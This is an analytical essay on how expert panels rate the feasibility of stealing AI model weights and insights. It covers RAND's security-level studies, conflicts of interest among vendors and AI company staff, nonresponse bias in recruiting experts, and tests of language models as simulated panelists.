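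Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite what is evidently the same case as an example of the risk from former employees. But Ding copied everything while he still worked at Google, so better exit interviews would have come too late to prevent the uploads. Monitoring current employees' uploads might have caught him much earlier. When researchers sort their evidence by attack vector, classifying this case under former or current employees therefore affects which measures it supports.

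### Why human routes came first in the 2026 study

Participants in the workshop for the 2026 study consistently treated human intelligence as the most important threat. Three of the 20 people consulted specialized in it, a larger share than the two insider-threat specialists in the 2024 study, so the panel's makeup could help explain the result. But the subject also changed from model weights to ideas that an employee can carry out in their head, so even a panel without human intelligence specialists would have had good reason to worry more about people in the 2026 study.

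The three specialists couldn't have produced high ratings by themselves. If all three had voted "feasible" on an attack vector and the other 17 had voted "not feasible", the simplest conversion to a five-point scale would give a score of 1.6. They might have persuaded others in discussion, but judging by the study's labels, they may not have attended the workshop. The 2024 panel had a smaller share of specialists and also came to agree that insiders were a serious risk, so the specialists are less likely to explain the 2026 result. The two studies aren't independent, though, because the second started from the first one's framework.

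The workshop's agenda may have contributed. One of its three central questions was what counts as an algorithmic insight, and the researchers' notes on that question include the point that someone could share one in a 30-minute call. People who have just discussed how easily an idea can spread in conversation are likely to think of employees when they discuss threats.

The priority given to human intelligence also doesn't mean that it scored high on feasibility. The researchers name five kinds of attack as feasible even for amateurs, and only the risk from former employees falls into the study's human intelligence category, though social engineering (tricking people into helping an attacker) also works through people. Yet the study's summary describes human intelligence threats in general as highly feasible for every class of attacker. That is hard to believe of candidate placement, which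 scored 1 for OC1 through OC3 in 2024, and readers can't check whether the experts had changed their minds without the 2026 scores.

Participants may have put human intelligence first partly because it is hard to defend against. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that technical controls alone can't stop employees from leaking secrets by accident. A security engineer who can patch servers but has no tools to prevent leaks in conference conversations might well rank the conversations first, even if an insight were equally likely to leak through either.

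To separate these explanations, researchers could ask one panel to rate the same human attacks twice, once for weights and once for insights. If every profession gave higher ratings for insights, the subject would explain much of the difference between the two studies. If the human intelligence specialists gave higher ratings than everyone else for both, the makeup of the panels would matter too. Neither RAND study made this comparison.

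## Security vendors, AI company staff and others with an interest in the answer

An expert can know how likely an attack is to succeed and still have a reason to give a different number. A company that sells shielded rooms earns more if panels take eavesdropping on electronic emissions seriously, while a developer that would have to build the rooms saves money if panels dismiss it. In *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015) call this motivational bias, in which wanting or fearing an outcome affects how people judge it. They contrast it with cognitive bias, which is faulty reasoning such as judging a combination of events more likely than one of those events alone.

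Experts with no stake in the answer also make mistakes, either because they reason badly or because they lack evidence, like a defender who never sees the quiet intrusions. Some of these mistakes are easy to fix. People who overestimate how likely a combination of events is usually accept the correction once someone explains the logic. Overconfidence is much harder to fix, and Montibeller and von Winterfeldt consider every motivational bias hard to correct. An interested expert can look at the same new evidence as everyone else and give more weight to the parts that suit them.

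Panelists can give biased ratings without lying. Software teams, for example, often underestimate how long a project will take even when they have nothing to gain from an early date. Asking panelists whether their interests affect their ratings would therefore reveal only the biases they know about. Researchers also know much less about motivational biases than about cognitive ones. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt found only anecdotal evidence for the motivational bias that matters most here, in which people shade their estimates to favor an option they prefer.

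Caution is also a motive, and some risk assessments deliberately use cautious estimates at every step. An expert might put each of the three parts of RAND's 2024 estimate (the weakness, the ability to exploit it and the willingness to go ahead) at 50 percent, for a product of 12.5 percent and a score of 1. Raising any one part by ten percentage points to be careful would look reasonable, but raising all three brings the product to 21.6 percent, a score of 2, and makes the countermeasures a requirement.

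A vendor's high rating could reflect its experience or its commercial interest, and one rating isn't enough to tell which. Comparing vendors with independent specialists who have similar experience might help. Suppose vendors give 1.5 points more to the attack their product stops than to other attacks, while the specialists give it one point more. Experience could then explain one point of the difference, and the remaining half point may come from commercial interest. Neither RAND study published the scores needed for this comparison.

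### Who gains from which score

A vendor gains most when a score rises from 1 to 2, because RAND's placement rule requires countermeasures starting at 2. For example, side-channel attacks, which shielding helps prevent, scored 1 for OC3. If they had scored 2, every developer aiming for SL3 would have needed measures against them, and the market for those measures would be larger. Raising their OC4 score from 2 to 5 would change no requirement, although it might help in a sales pitch.

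The same vendor may want a low score for a different attack. One of RAND's attack vectors is penetrating physical hardware security, and experts rating it assume that the victim already has the security hardware. A high score therefore implies that the product often fails. A maker of tamper-resistant hardware would want panels to believe that intruders can easily reach an unprotected machine but can't easily break into a protected one. A company that sells security testing has no such conflict, since any successful attack gives customers a reason to buy more tests.

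The gap scores in the 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare ratings of attacks and defenses, so they might not reveal a vendor's exaggeration. If the vendor overstates the attack and the effectiveness of its own product by the same amount, a simple subtraction leaves the gap unchanged. The security level that includes the vendor's product would still look about right.

AI company staff can have reasons to overrate or underrate attacks. The 2026 framework's fourth level includes strict rules on international travel and reviews of employees' social media, and its fifth level bans remote work on the protected insights and includes onsite living quarters. A head of research who expects to lose good people over such rules has a reason to find the attacks far-fetched. A security chief may want high scores because they support a request for a bigger budget.

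The company as a whole might also want high scores if it expects the requirements to become law, because a large company can afford them more easily than its smaller rivals. A hypothetical security program costing $50 million a year would take 0.5 percent of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, but half at one that earns $100 million.

RAND's instructions in 2024 removed one likely motive for experts to understate how feasible attacks are. Experts rated attacks on an average technology company with basic security, so a security chief could call an attack feasible without admitting that it would work on their own employer. The panel included both security staff and other senior staff from AI companies, whose interests may have partly canceled out, though nobody has measured whether they did.

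Government offices could gain work from high scores. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some measures at the top two levels may be impossible without government help, so if developers adopted those measures, an agency that vets staff or approves secure buildings would have more to do. An intelligence service could prefer low scores. If it uses a particular method to spy on foreign companies, it would want companies to think the method impractical, and an officer who knows the method works might have to stay quiet about it anyway.

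Researchers have interests as well. An academic who discovered a side channel would like it to matter outside the laboratory, and a group whose scores others have started using would find it awkward to publish very different ones two years later. Donations helped pay for both RAND studies. RAND said in the 2026 report that its clients and donors do not influence its findings, but donors can still affect which questions researchers have the money to study.

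### What vendors publish about attacks

Vendors' public reports provide the most direct evidence that commercial interests affect what people know about threats. Security companies investigate attackers and publish some of the results for free, partly to win customers for their paid reports and protection services. For *A tale of two cybers* (2021), Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay collected 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 from companies and 71 from independent research centers. They expected companies to neglect attacks on civil society, which includes activists, journalists and charities, because these groups can seldom afford the companies' services.

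Of the 629 company reports, 82 (13 percent) discussed an attack on civil society, and only 22 made it their main subject. These numbers alone don't show neglect, because nobody knows what share of all attacks have such targets. The researchers found stronger evidence in the reports on APT28, a hacking group attributed to Russian military intelligence. In one of the group's phishing campaigns, which used deceptive messages to steal passwords, 21 percent of the targets belonged to civil society. In another, the security company SecureWorks put the figure at 36 percent. Yet only 15 of the 57 company reports on APT28 mentioned civil society, and two gave it priority.

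The researchers acknowledge that counting reports can't prove why companies wrote about some attacks and left out others, and that independent centers favor civil society in their own choice of subjects. Companies may also have left out some attacks because they didn't know about them. Vendors presumably learn a lot from their customers' networks, so they may all miss an attack on an activist who isn't a customer. A vendor's business would then affect what it knows as well as what it chooses to publish, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the two effects apart.

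Vendors probably don't neglect AI developers the way they neglect activists, because AI developers are much better customers. They are rich and well known, and their likely attackers include the states that vendors like to write about. But vendors also prefer to report on unusual methods. A researcher at a security company told Maschmeyer and colleagues that an attack needs something unique to get into a public report, such as a previously unknown flaw or a new tactic. Most reports on APT28 focused on the group's sophisticated methods, and only nine mentioned stealing passwords through phishing.

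A panelist who learned about state hackers mainly from vendors' reports could easily overrate rare tools and underrate stolen passwords. The vendors' interest would then affect the score even if the panelist had nothing to sell, and checking the panel for conflicts of interest wouldn't reveal it.

Surveys of cybercrime losses also exaggerate threats, but mostly for statistical reasons. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, explain how a single answer can dominate a national estimate. If a survey of 1,000 people stands for a population of 200 million, each respondent represents 200,000 people, and one false claim of a $50,000 loss adds $10 billion to the total. In the US Federal Trade Commission's 2006 identity theft survey, the researchers discarded two of about 5,000 answers. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate, roughly tripling it.

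People can overstate a loss in these surveys by any amount but can't report one below zero, so nothing naturally offsets exaggerated claims. The resulting estimate is too high even if most respondents are honest and the organizers have no stake in it. An organizer that sells protection would probably have less reason to look for the error, though Florêncio and Herley didn't test this.

Two researchers at Microsoft, which sells security products, wrote that "no faith whatever can be placed" in cybercrime surveys, so an employer's interest doesn't always determine what its researchers conclude. A colleague argued for a small exception to that verdict in a blog post about their paper, *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2011).

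A security panel is less exposed to this problem because its rating scale has a maximum. On a panel of ten, one person who answers 5 instead of 1 raises the mean by 0.4, however much money is at stake. If only three people answer, the same change raises it by about 1.3, so an interested expert has much more influence over the rating of an unusual attack that few others can judge.

Neither study measured how expert panelists with commercial interests rate attacks, and no newer study appears to have done so. Maschmeyer and colleagues give good reason to suspect that vendors affect what panelists have read, but how a vendor's own employee would score an attack is still a guess.

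### The Pattern Labs co-author

Dan Lahav, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report with five others, worked for Pattern Labs, a company now called Irregular that sells security work to AI developers. RAND disclosed the affiliation in the report's first footnote. Lahav had also co-written the 2023 interim report. Irregular says on its web page about the 2024 report that its chief executive co-authored it and that the framework can help developers' security teams.

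Security vendors have a conflict of interest. RAND concluded that developers would have to invest far more in security than they seemed likely to, and a vendor would benefit if they did. It could also benefit if RAND's levels became the standard way of describing what developers need, even if every score were correct, because customers would already know one of the people who wrote the levels.

A security firm that tests several AI developers may know things that hardly anyone else does. A developer's own security staff know one company well, and government specialists may know a lot about attackers but little about how AI researchers work. The testing firm can see which protections developers have actually installed and how their engineers get around them. It can also try attacks on the specialized software that runs AI models. The 2024 experts were especially unsure about AI-specific attacks,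 so leaving out people with this experience would have been a serious loss.

Client confidentiality limits what security testers can tell a panel, much as secrecy limits what intelligence officers can share. But testers usually have more to gain financially than officers do, since they may also sell the remedy.

No evidence has been found so far that Lahav's affiliation changed a score. The authors could have influenced the scores, because they turned experts' ranges and remarks into numbers. RAND doesn't say which authors did this or how they settled disagreements. RAND's general safeguards include staff training on conflicts of interest, project screening and mandatory disclosure. Two peer reviewers, one from outside RAND, commented on the report.

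Someone with access to the original answers could check this by asking people with no ties to security companies, who hadn't seen the published table, to convert the same remarks into scores. If the new scores were about the same, the affiliation probably made no difference at this stage. If they were consistently lower for the attacks that Irregular's services address, the affiliation might have raised the published scores, but the authors' greater knowledge of those attacks might also explain the difference.

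A recommendation that benefits vendors is weak evidence that vendors influenced it. At the fourth level of the 2026 framework, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for independent security assessments and simulated attacks on each compartment of a developer's secrets, which testing companies sell. None of the study's six authors lists a security company as a current employer, and they may have recommended outside tests simply because tests find weaknesses.

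### What the "personal interest" code recorded

The 2026 researchers looked for signs that participants' circumstances affected their views. When labeling statements from the workshop and interviews, they used the label "personal interest" for the influence of someone's background, expertise or motivation on how important they considered an issue. The report's main chapters and its appendix on methods give no results for this label, so readers don't know how often the researchers applied it or to which professions.

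The results might have been inconclusive, because the definition covers both knowledge and motive. Suppose a hardware engineer says that shielding is essential because she has measured emissions from unshielded machines, and a salesman says the same because he sells shielding. Both statements fit the definition, so a combined count would treat them alike, although a reader would want to give the engineer's view more weight than the salesman's.

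The researchers also had to recognize the influence from what people said, which makes someone who talks openly about their employer's products easier to label than someone with a larger stake who never mentions it. The label concerned the importance of issues, not the feasibility of attacks, and the researchers didn't apply it to people who had only filled in worksheets.

Organizers could keep a better record of participants' interests by asking each of them, before the discussion, what they, their employer or their clients sell, what they own shares in, and which measures would cost their organization the most. They could then compare the ratings of people with and without a stake in each attack. With 20 participants, few of whom would have a stake in the same thing, the comparison would detect only large differences, but it would at least help separate professional experience from financial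 interest.

### What to do with an interested expert

For motivational bias, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt most often suggest using several experts with different points of view. A panel might include both a company that sells a security measure and one that would have to pay for it. If they exaggerate by the same amount in opposite directions, the average is accurate. But organizers cannot check the amounts, and a panel of advocates could produce a sensible-looking average by luck.

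Another of their suggestions is an imaginary bet. Suppose a vendor says that an attack has a 70 percent chance of success. The interviewer could ask whether the vendor would rather win a prize if the attack worked in a fair test, or enter a lottery with a 70 percent chance of winning the same prize. Someone who prefers the lottery presumably believes that the true chance is lower than 70 percent. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report that most experts reveal a preference when faced with such bets, and then readily adjust their estimates. This should work best on people who don't realize that they are exaggerating, because a vendor who does realize it can claim to find both bets equally attractive.

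**Exclusion** is the simplest rule, but it loses the most knowledge. Excluding everyone who works or has worked at an AI company would have removed more than half of the 2024 panel. Excluding vendors might remove the only person who has ever tried a particular attack.

Excluding only one side can also make the score less accurate. In an invented example, the correct score is 2. Three neutral experts say 2, five employees of AI companies say 1, and two vendors say 4. The mean is 1.9, which rounds to 2. If the organizers exclude the vendors because their conflict of interest is more obvious, the mean falls to 1.4, the score becomes 1 and the requirement disappears. Although the vendors exaggerated the most, their high scores had offset the low scores from the larger group of employees.

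Disclosing experts' interests keeps their knowledge on the panel and takes almost no effort, but readers can't really use the information to correct the scores. A footnote saying that an author works for a security company doesn't tell them which of 38 attack vectors the company has a stake in, or whether to subtract half a point or nothing. Careful readers might end up distrusting sound scores. Disclosure also conflicts with anonymity, which some of the 2024 experts wanted. A panel could get around this by reporting, for each attack vector, how many of the people who rated it sell a countermeasure or would have to pay for one.

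In **a hearing without a vote**, interested experts present evidence and answer questions, then leave before the others score. This suits a vendor with a stake in one or two attacks, who could still vote on the rest. The panel loses the presenter's estimate, which may be the best informed, but a persuasive presentation can still influence every remaining vote. If nobody else understands the subject well enough to challenge the presenter, the panel may simply adopt the presenter's estimate.

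**Separating advocates from evaluators** goes further, and comes from US studies of earthquake hazards at nuclear plants. In the 1980s, two large studies of plants in the eastern United States reached very different results. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), set up to work out a better method, concluded that many of the main pitfalls were in procedure rather than in earthquake science. It published its guidance in 1997, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued further guidelines in 2012 and 2018.

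In a study that follows the SSHAC guidance, a proponent argues for a model, often their own. A resource expert presents data or methods without taking a side. Evaluators question both, then decide how much weight each credible interpretation deserves, including those they dislike. The same scientist may be a proponent and an evaluator at different times, but must make clear which role they are in and stop advocating when they evaluate. In the more elaborate studies, a separate group of peer reviewers follows the work and can object before the results are final.

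For a panel on AI developers, a shielding company could be the proponent of the view that states would use emissions to steal weights, and a developer's head of research could argue that they wouldn't bother. An engineer who has measured emissions could serve as the resource expert. The evaluators would then have to explain why they believed one side, which gives readers more to judge than a number alone and makes it harder for participants to present their interests as expertise.

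The method is slow, and there are far more routes to developers' secrets than one panel could examine this way. Organizers would have to save it for scores that are both disputed and close to the line between 1 and 2. It also needs evaluators who understand the subject but have no strong interest in the answer, and AI security is a small field that may not have many. Letting people switch roles helps with the shortage, but it relies on them to set aside interests they may not notice.

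Secrecy is probably the bigger obstacle. Earthquake scientists can argue over the same records of past earthquakes, but evaluators on a security panel can't weigh evidence they aren't allowed to see, so they would again have to judge the person instead.

An older procedure, from a study of the risks of nuclear power plants, is a compromise that takes fewer resources. According to Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, the experts first exchanged views, then studied the question separately. They met again to discuss their approaches but not their probabilities, and interviewers then took each expert's estimates separately. After seeing and discussing the results, the experts could revise their estimates, and the organizers averaged them without requiring agreement. This lets people challenge an interested expert's reasoning before they know that expert's estimate, but the estimate still goes into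 the average.

### When the judged party chooses the judge

These rules cover people already on the panel, but whoever chooses them may also have an interest in the answer. Six US companies are now in this position because they are choosing their own outside auditors. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026 that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In December they agreed that by the end of the month each would set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). The accord is voluntary and has no penalty for missing the deadline.

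The auditors' stated job is to monitor model safety, which does not necessarily include protecting the weights from theft, since a model that refuses every dangerous request can still be stored on a poorly guarded server. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Those standards may clarify whether security against theft is covered. For now, the agreement illustrates how a judge is chosen but provides little information about how anyone will rate attacks.

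A company that chooses its own auditor can get a favorable rating even if the auditor is honest. Suppose five firms would each rate the company without bias, but their ratings vary by chance around the correct score of 2, with a standard deviation of half a point. If the company can tell from the firms' earlier work which is the most lenient and hires that one, the expected rating is about 1.4, which would round to 1 on RAND's scale. Checking the auditor for conflicts of interest would not reveal the problem, because it has no motive to shade the rating. An auditor that hopes for a second contract might be even more lenient.

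One reason to let the company choose its auditor is that auditors need access to sensitive systems, and a company will probably show more to people it trusts. If a government office chose instead, or drew a name at random from a list of qualified firms, the company couldn't pick the most lenient firm. But the company might then share only what it had to, and an auditor who sees very little can be as wrong as a lenient one.

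A developer that commissioned its own panel on theft would have the same opportunity. It could disclose every financial tie and follow the voting rules exactly, but still get low scores by inviting experts who had already called the strongest attacks unrealistic.

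## Who agrees to take part, and whether language models can replace those who do not

Even a balanced invitation list can produce a lopsided panel if the people who decline would have given different scores from those who accept. Neither RAND study reports how many people declined. The best figures come from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a related study by SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management. The study estimates how much AI could help criminals and states attack targets such as companies and power plants. It doesn't cover theft from AI developers, so it is evidence about recruiting a panel, not about how feasible it is to steal model weights.

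### Nine of 43

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts who had an established track record or had taken part in similar studies. Nine (21 percent) accepted. The researchers call the nine a "convenience" sample, meaning the people they could get.

The nine experts judged one scenario, in which a criminal group (OC3, about ten people with roughly $1 million) breaks into a small or medium-sized company, copies and encrypts its data, and demands a ransom. They received figures for the attack without AI, such as the number of groups attempting it and the chance that each step succeeds. They then estimated how each figure would change if the criminals had an AI model that could solve hacking problems up to a given difficulty.

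Each expert estimated ten figures at each of five levels of difficulty, for a total of 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay within that range. The first round required 200 numbers from each expert, plus written reasons. The experts then discussed the results in an online workshop led by superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) and submitted a second round of estimates.

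All this took weeks or months. SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* puts the cost of one scenario at $10,000 and the time at eight weeks. Even if the nine experts had split all of that money, each would have received about $1,100, less than a consultant charging $300 an hour would earn in four hours. The team reduced the work by skipping any step that already had at least an 85 percent chance of success without AI. Lorenz and Fritz, who later analyzed the answers, found that the experts still left 13 percent of the spaces for their reasons blank.

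On such a small panel, one person's mistake can greatly affect the result. One expert's estimate was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of difficulty. The experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Some gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as one would hope, but for others the width of the range had almost no relation to that distance.

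### Who such a process loses

Murray and colleagues don't report why the other 34 experts didn't take part, and some may not have replied. Other attempts to recruit security professionals suggest several likely reasons.

Secrecy is probably the hardest obstacle to overcome. Kotulic and Clark (2004), in *Why there aren't more information security research studies*, describe their failure to test a model of how companies manage security risks. *Critical Success Factors for an Effective Security Risk Management Program* reports that five companies agreed to interviews but withdrew when they saw the draft questionnaire. Over several months Kotulic contacted 38 more, and one agreed to take part on a limited basis, leaving one participant out of 43 companies. A revised survey then went to more than 1,500 senior managers at large companies, and fewer than 2 percent returned it. Kotulic and Clark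 blamed the sensitivity and complexity of the questions.

The five companies that withdrew had been willing to take part until they learned what the questions were. A panel on AI developers could lose people in the same way. An intelligence officer who knows of successful side-channel attacks might decline after reading a worksheet that asks about them, especially if it asks for written reasons, while someone with no secret knowledge can answer freely. Losing the officer would probably lower the score. AI company staff and hired testers might also decline, because their contracts may require an employer's or client's permission to discuss weaknesses.

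Lack of time excludes other people. Recruiting 15 managers of security awareness programs for *What Keeps People Secure is That They Met The Security Team* (2024) took from May to September 2023, and three others agreed but then dropped out because they were too busy. People who start a task may not finish it. In *Honeyquest* (2024), a study of traps meant to deceive attackers, 77 volunteers began an online questionnaire, but the researchers discarded the answers of 30 who hadn't completed eight warm-up questions. An incident responder in the middle of a serious attack is unlikely to have time for 50 estimates, so a panel could miss the defenders with the most recent experience.

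Experts outside the organizers' network may never get an invitation. *Human Factors in Security Research* (2021), a review of studies from 2008 to 2018, found that researchers most often recruited experts through personal contacts and university channels. SaferAI was interested in people who had joined similar studies, which probably favored those whom researchers already knew. Its report's co-authors include Asher Brass Gershovich, who is also first author on the 2026 RAND study, and people from RAND and Irregular. The report doesn't show which co-authors, if any, were among the nine.

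A large mailing list can be just as narrow. Shostack + Friends Blog's *CSI/FBI Survey considered harmful* (2006) criticized a well-known computer crime survey that went only to 5,000 members of one organization, of whom just over 12 percent answered. The 600 or so answers came from the minority of one group that chose to reply, though they could look like a broad sample of the profession.

People who doubt the exercise may also stay away. A commenter on SaferAI's post argued that asking experts directly about total damage would work better than multiplying many narrow estimates, which leave out important effects such as criminals rushing to copy a profitable attack or companies improving their defenses after heavy losses. SaferAI's team replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that broad ones might leave each expert imagining a different scenario. The team lacked the time and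 the money to pay experts, so it hadn't compared the two approaches.

Someone who shares the commenter's doubts has little reason to fill in 50 sets of boxes, so the panel would tend to consist of people who think the questions have useful answers. Some skeptics still take part, since some of SaferAI's experts objected that certain hacking problems had little to do with the attack step they were rating.

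### How far refusals can move a result

The average score of the people who take part differs from the average for everyone invited by

bias = share who refused × (mean of those who took part − mean of those who refused)

With 34 of 43 experts refusing, the share who refused is 0.79. If the participants' scores are on average half a point higher than the scores of those who refused would have been, the participants' average is 0.79 × 0.5 = 0.4 points higher than the average for all 43 would have been. That could change a security requirement. For example, if all 43 would have averaged 1.2, the participants' average would be 1.6, which rounds to 2 and adds a countermeasure.

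If the experts who take part and those who refuse would give the same average score, refusals don't bias the result, however many there are. A low acceptance rate is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that a score is wrong.

Inviting more people doesn't reduce the bias from nonresponse if the same share refuses and the difference between those who answer and those who refuse stays the same. Sivo and colleagues (2006) discuss how nonresponse affects confidence intervals, the ranges around an average that show its uncertainty. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 1. Nine answers give a 95 percent interval of about 0.8 on either side of their mean, wide enough to cover a bias of 0.4. Ninety answers from 430 invitations narrow the interval to about 0.2 on either side, but the bias is still 0.4. The larger study would look much more precise, and its interval would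 usually miss the average for everyone invited.

Nobody knows how the 34 missing experts would have answered SaferAI's questions, but we can calculate worst-case limits. Suppose seven of the nine members of a panel like this one vote that an attack is feasible. The share of yes votes among all 43 invited experts would be 16 percent (7 ÷ 43) if the other 34 all said no, and 95 percent (41 ÷ 43) if they all said yes. The panel's 78 percent yes vote therefore doesn't establish that most of the invited experts agree. If no counts as 1 and yes as 5 on a five-point scale, the limits are average scores of 1.7 and 4.8.

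The 34 missing experts would probably not all vote the same way. If the organizers assume that the missing experts' share of yes votes is within 20 percentage points of the participants' share, the limits narrow to 62 and 94 percent, and yes would still have a majority if that assumption is right. Better recruitment narrows the limits without any assumption. If 36 of the 43 had answered and 28 had said yes, the same 78 percent, the limits would be 65 and 81 percent.

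These limits apply only to people on the invitation list. If the organizers never thought to invite an insider-threat specialist, the calculation doesn't account for that person's absence.

### What anonymity, pay and shorter tasks can change

Anonymity can reassure an expert who is afraid of embarrassing an employer. It reassures a former intelligence officer much less, because revealing a secret is illegal whether or not the officer's name appears in the report. Anonymity also makes a survey harder to run. *Surveying Vulnerable Populations* (2020) surveyed staff of civil society organizations without giving them identifiers, so the researchers couldn't pay them directly. The organizers of a fully anonymous security panel also couldn't check a respondent's claim to be a former state hacker. A trusted third party could verify people's backgrounds and keep their names from the researchers.

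Trusted intermediaries can also help with recruitment. For *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019), researchers asked hacking-contest teams and companies that run bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) to pass on their invitations, so that members wouldn't dismiss them as spam. The researchers then contacted volunteers in random order, ten at a time, so the people who replied fastest didn't automatically fill the places.

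Incentives generally seem to help. *Surveying Vulnerable Populations* cites research showing that incentives and summaries of the results raise response rates in online surveys without affecting the quality of the answers. The incentives can be small if the task is short and harmless. *Will You Trust This TLS Certificate?* (2022) easily recruited IT professionals at a conference booth for a 30-to-40-minute task by offering simple conference merchandise. But those people had already taken time off to attend the conference, and the task did not require them to explain how to steal their employer's secrets.

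People's stated willingness to take part in studies is a poor guide to whether they will. In *Engaging Company Developers in Security Research Studies*, 96.5 percent of 340 professionals said they would take part in security studies. All 340 had just agreed to answer a survey on that subject, so the people most likely to refuse were probably missing.

Shortening the task could help the most, provided the organizers assign the questions at random. Suppose each expert answers only a third of the questions and, as a result, 27 of the 43 invited accept instead of nine. Each question still gets about nine answers, but only 37 percent of those invited refuse, so a half-point difference between those who accept and those who refuse shifts the result by 0.19 instead of 0.4. If experts chose their own questions, they could skip the sensitive ones, and some of the bias would return. Random assignment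 also means asking some people about attacks they know little about, so it works best among experts with similar knowledge.

A higher acceptance rate can increase the bias. Suppose nine participants give an average score of 2.5 and the 34 others invited would average 2, which makes the average for all 43 about 2.1. The organizers then offer better pay, which attracts 12 of the 34, mostly security vendors, who give an average score of 3. The panel's average rises to 2.8, so the bias grows from 0.4 to 0.7 even though the acceptance rate has more than doubled.

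Organizers who still can't fill the panel may look for substitutes. Serafini, Gutfleisch and colleagues note in *On the Recruitment of Company Developers for Security Studies* that company developers have outperformed freelancers and computer science students in security studies, so people who are easier to recruit may give worse answers. The same may be true of language models, which are easier to obtain than any of these groups.

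### Five written roles

SaferAI needed thousands of estimates for nine scenarios, but had human experts for only one. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explain that they tried language models because few experts know both AI and a particular field of risk. For the cyber scenarios, the team used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had it answer as five imaginary experts. Each description included a line about the expert's bias:

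| Role | Background | Bias in the description |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive security specialist | Ten years in a security operations center | Cautious about what attackers can do |
| Malware reverse engineer | Antivirus research lab | Stresses technical difficulty |
| AI security researcher | PhD in computer science | Knows what AI models can and can't do |
| Threat intelligence analyst | Former intelligence community analyst | Knows how real attackers behave |
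| Security compliance officer | Professional certifications and regulatory experience | Risk-averse, stresses how well controls work |

The defender's description calls for "conservative estimates on attacker capabilities". None of the five is an offensive operator or an insider-threat specialist. That may not matter much for ransomware, but the nine scenarios also include espionage by a top-priority state operation (OC5), where both could be important.

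On the ransomware scenario, the model's probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15 percent. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, were up to 70 percent lower. These differences added up, so the human experts' estimates of how much AI would increase the total damage were much higher than the model's, sometimes more than ten times as high.

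The model's estimates also varied less between roles than the human estimates did between people, and its uncertainty ranges were narrower, especially for highly capable AI. In some cases it predicted that a more capable AI would help criminals less than a less capable one would, even though, according to the prompt, the more capable AI could solve every problem the other could.

The close match on probabilities is less impressive than it looks, because the human experts and the model started from the same figures for attacks without AI. One such figure was a 70 percent chance that the criminals gain higher privileges on the network. If both expect AI to help, both must answer between 70 and 100 percent, so their answers can differ by at most 30 percentage points. Their estimates of the number of criminal groups can differ by much more, because that number has no such upper limit.

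The human experts in this comparison were also the nine who had accepted the invitation. Even a perfect match would therefore show only that the model can reproduce the answers of people who take part, not that it can predict what the other 34 would have said.

### The tests in *Scalable Delphi*

Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels more thoroughly in *Scalable Delphi*, published in February 2026 and later revised. Fritz also co-wrote the SaferAI report, so the two projects aren't fully independent.

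Nobody knows the true probability of a future attack, so the researchers first tested simulated panels on questions with known answers. They showed the panels how well various AI systems had scored on a set of hacking problems, hid one score and asked for an estimate of it. Across three sets of problems, the correlation between the estimates and the true scores was 0.87 to 0.95 in the February version and 0.91 to 0.98 in the revised one, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

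The models used the information they received. On one set of problems, the correlation was above 0.85 when the researchers revealed which systems and problems the scores belonged to, and close to zero or negative when they concealed this. The models also did more than remember published scores. GPT-5.1 was off by an average of 4.5 percentage points in the estimation task, compared with 18.9 when it had to recall the same scores without any other information.

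These are good results, but estimating a missing test score is easier than rating an attack on an AI developer, because the scores of similar AI systems are a strong clue to the missing one. A panel rating bribery has no success rates for similar bribes to work from.

Lorenz and Fritz also compared simulated panels with human ones. On the malware questions where two human panels had differed by 16.6 percentage points, GPT-5.1 came within 5.0 points of one human panel on average, while Claude Opus 4.1 differed from the same panel by 12.8. The researchers then repeated SaferAI's ransomware exercise. For criminals using the most capable AI, the median estimates of two quantities were:

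| Quantity | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

GPT-5.1's estimate of the number of groups was close to the human experts' estimate, while Opus 4.1's was almost six times as high. SaferAI had found that Sonnet 4.5, another Anthropic model, tended to give lower quantities than the human experts. So no constant correction would turn a simulated panel's answer into a human one. The models' written reasons don't help much either, because GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 both mentioned the same limits on criminal groups, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but gave very different numbers.

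The choice of model mattered more than the choice of role. In the first round of the ransomware exercise, estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points between roles played by the same model, and by 4.8 points between models playing the same role. After the simulated experts saw a summary of each other's answers, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. When the researchers replaced all five professions in the malware exercise with general-purpose superforecasters, the estimates moved by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1.

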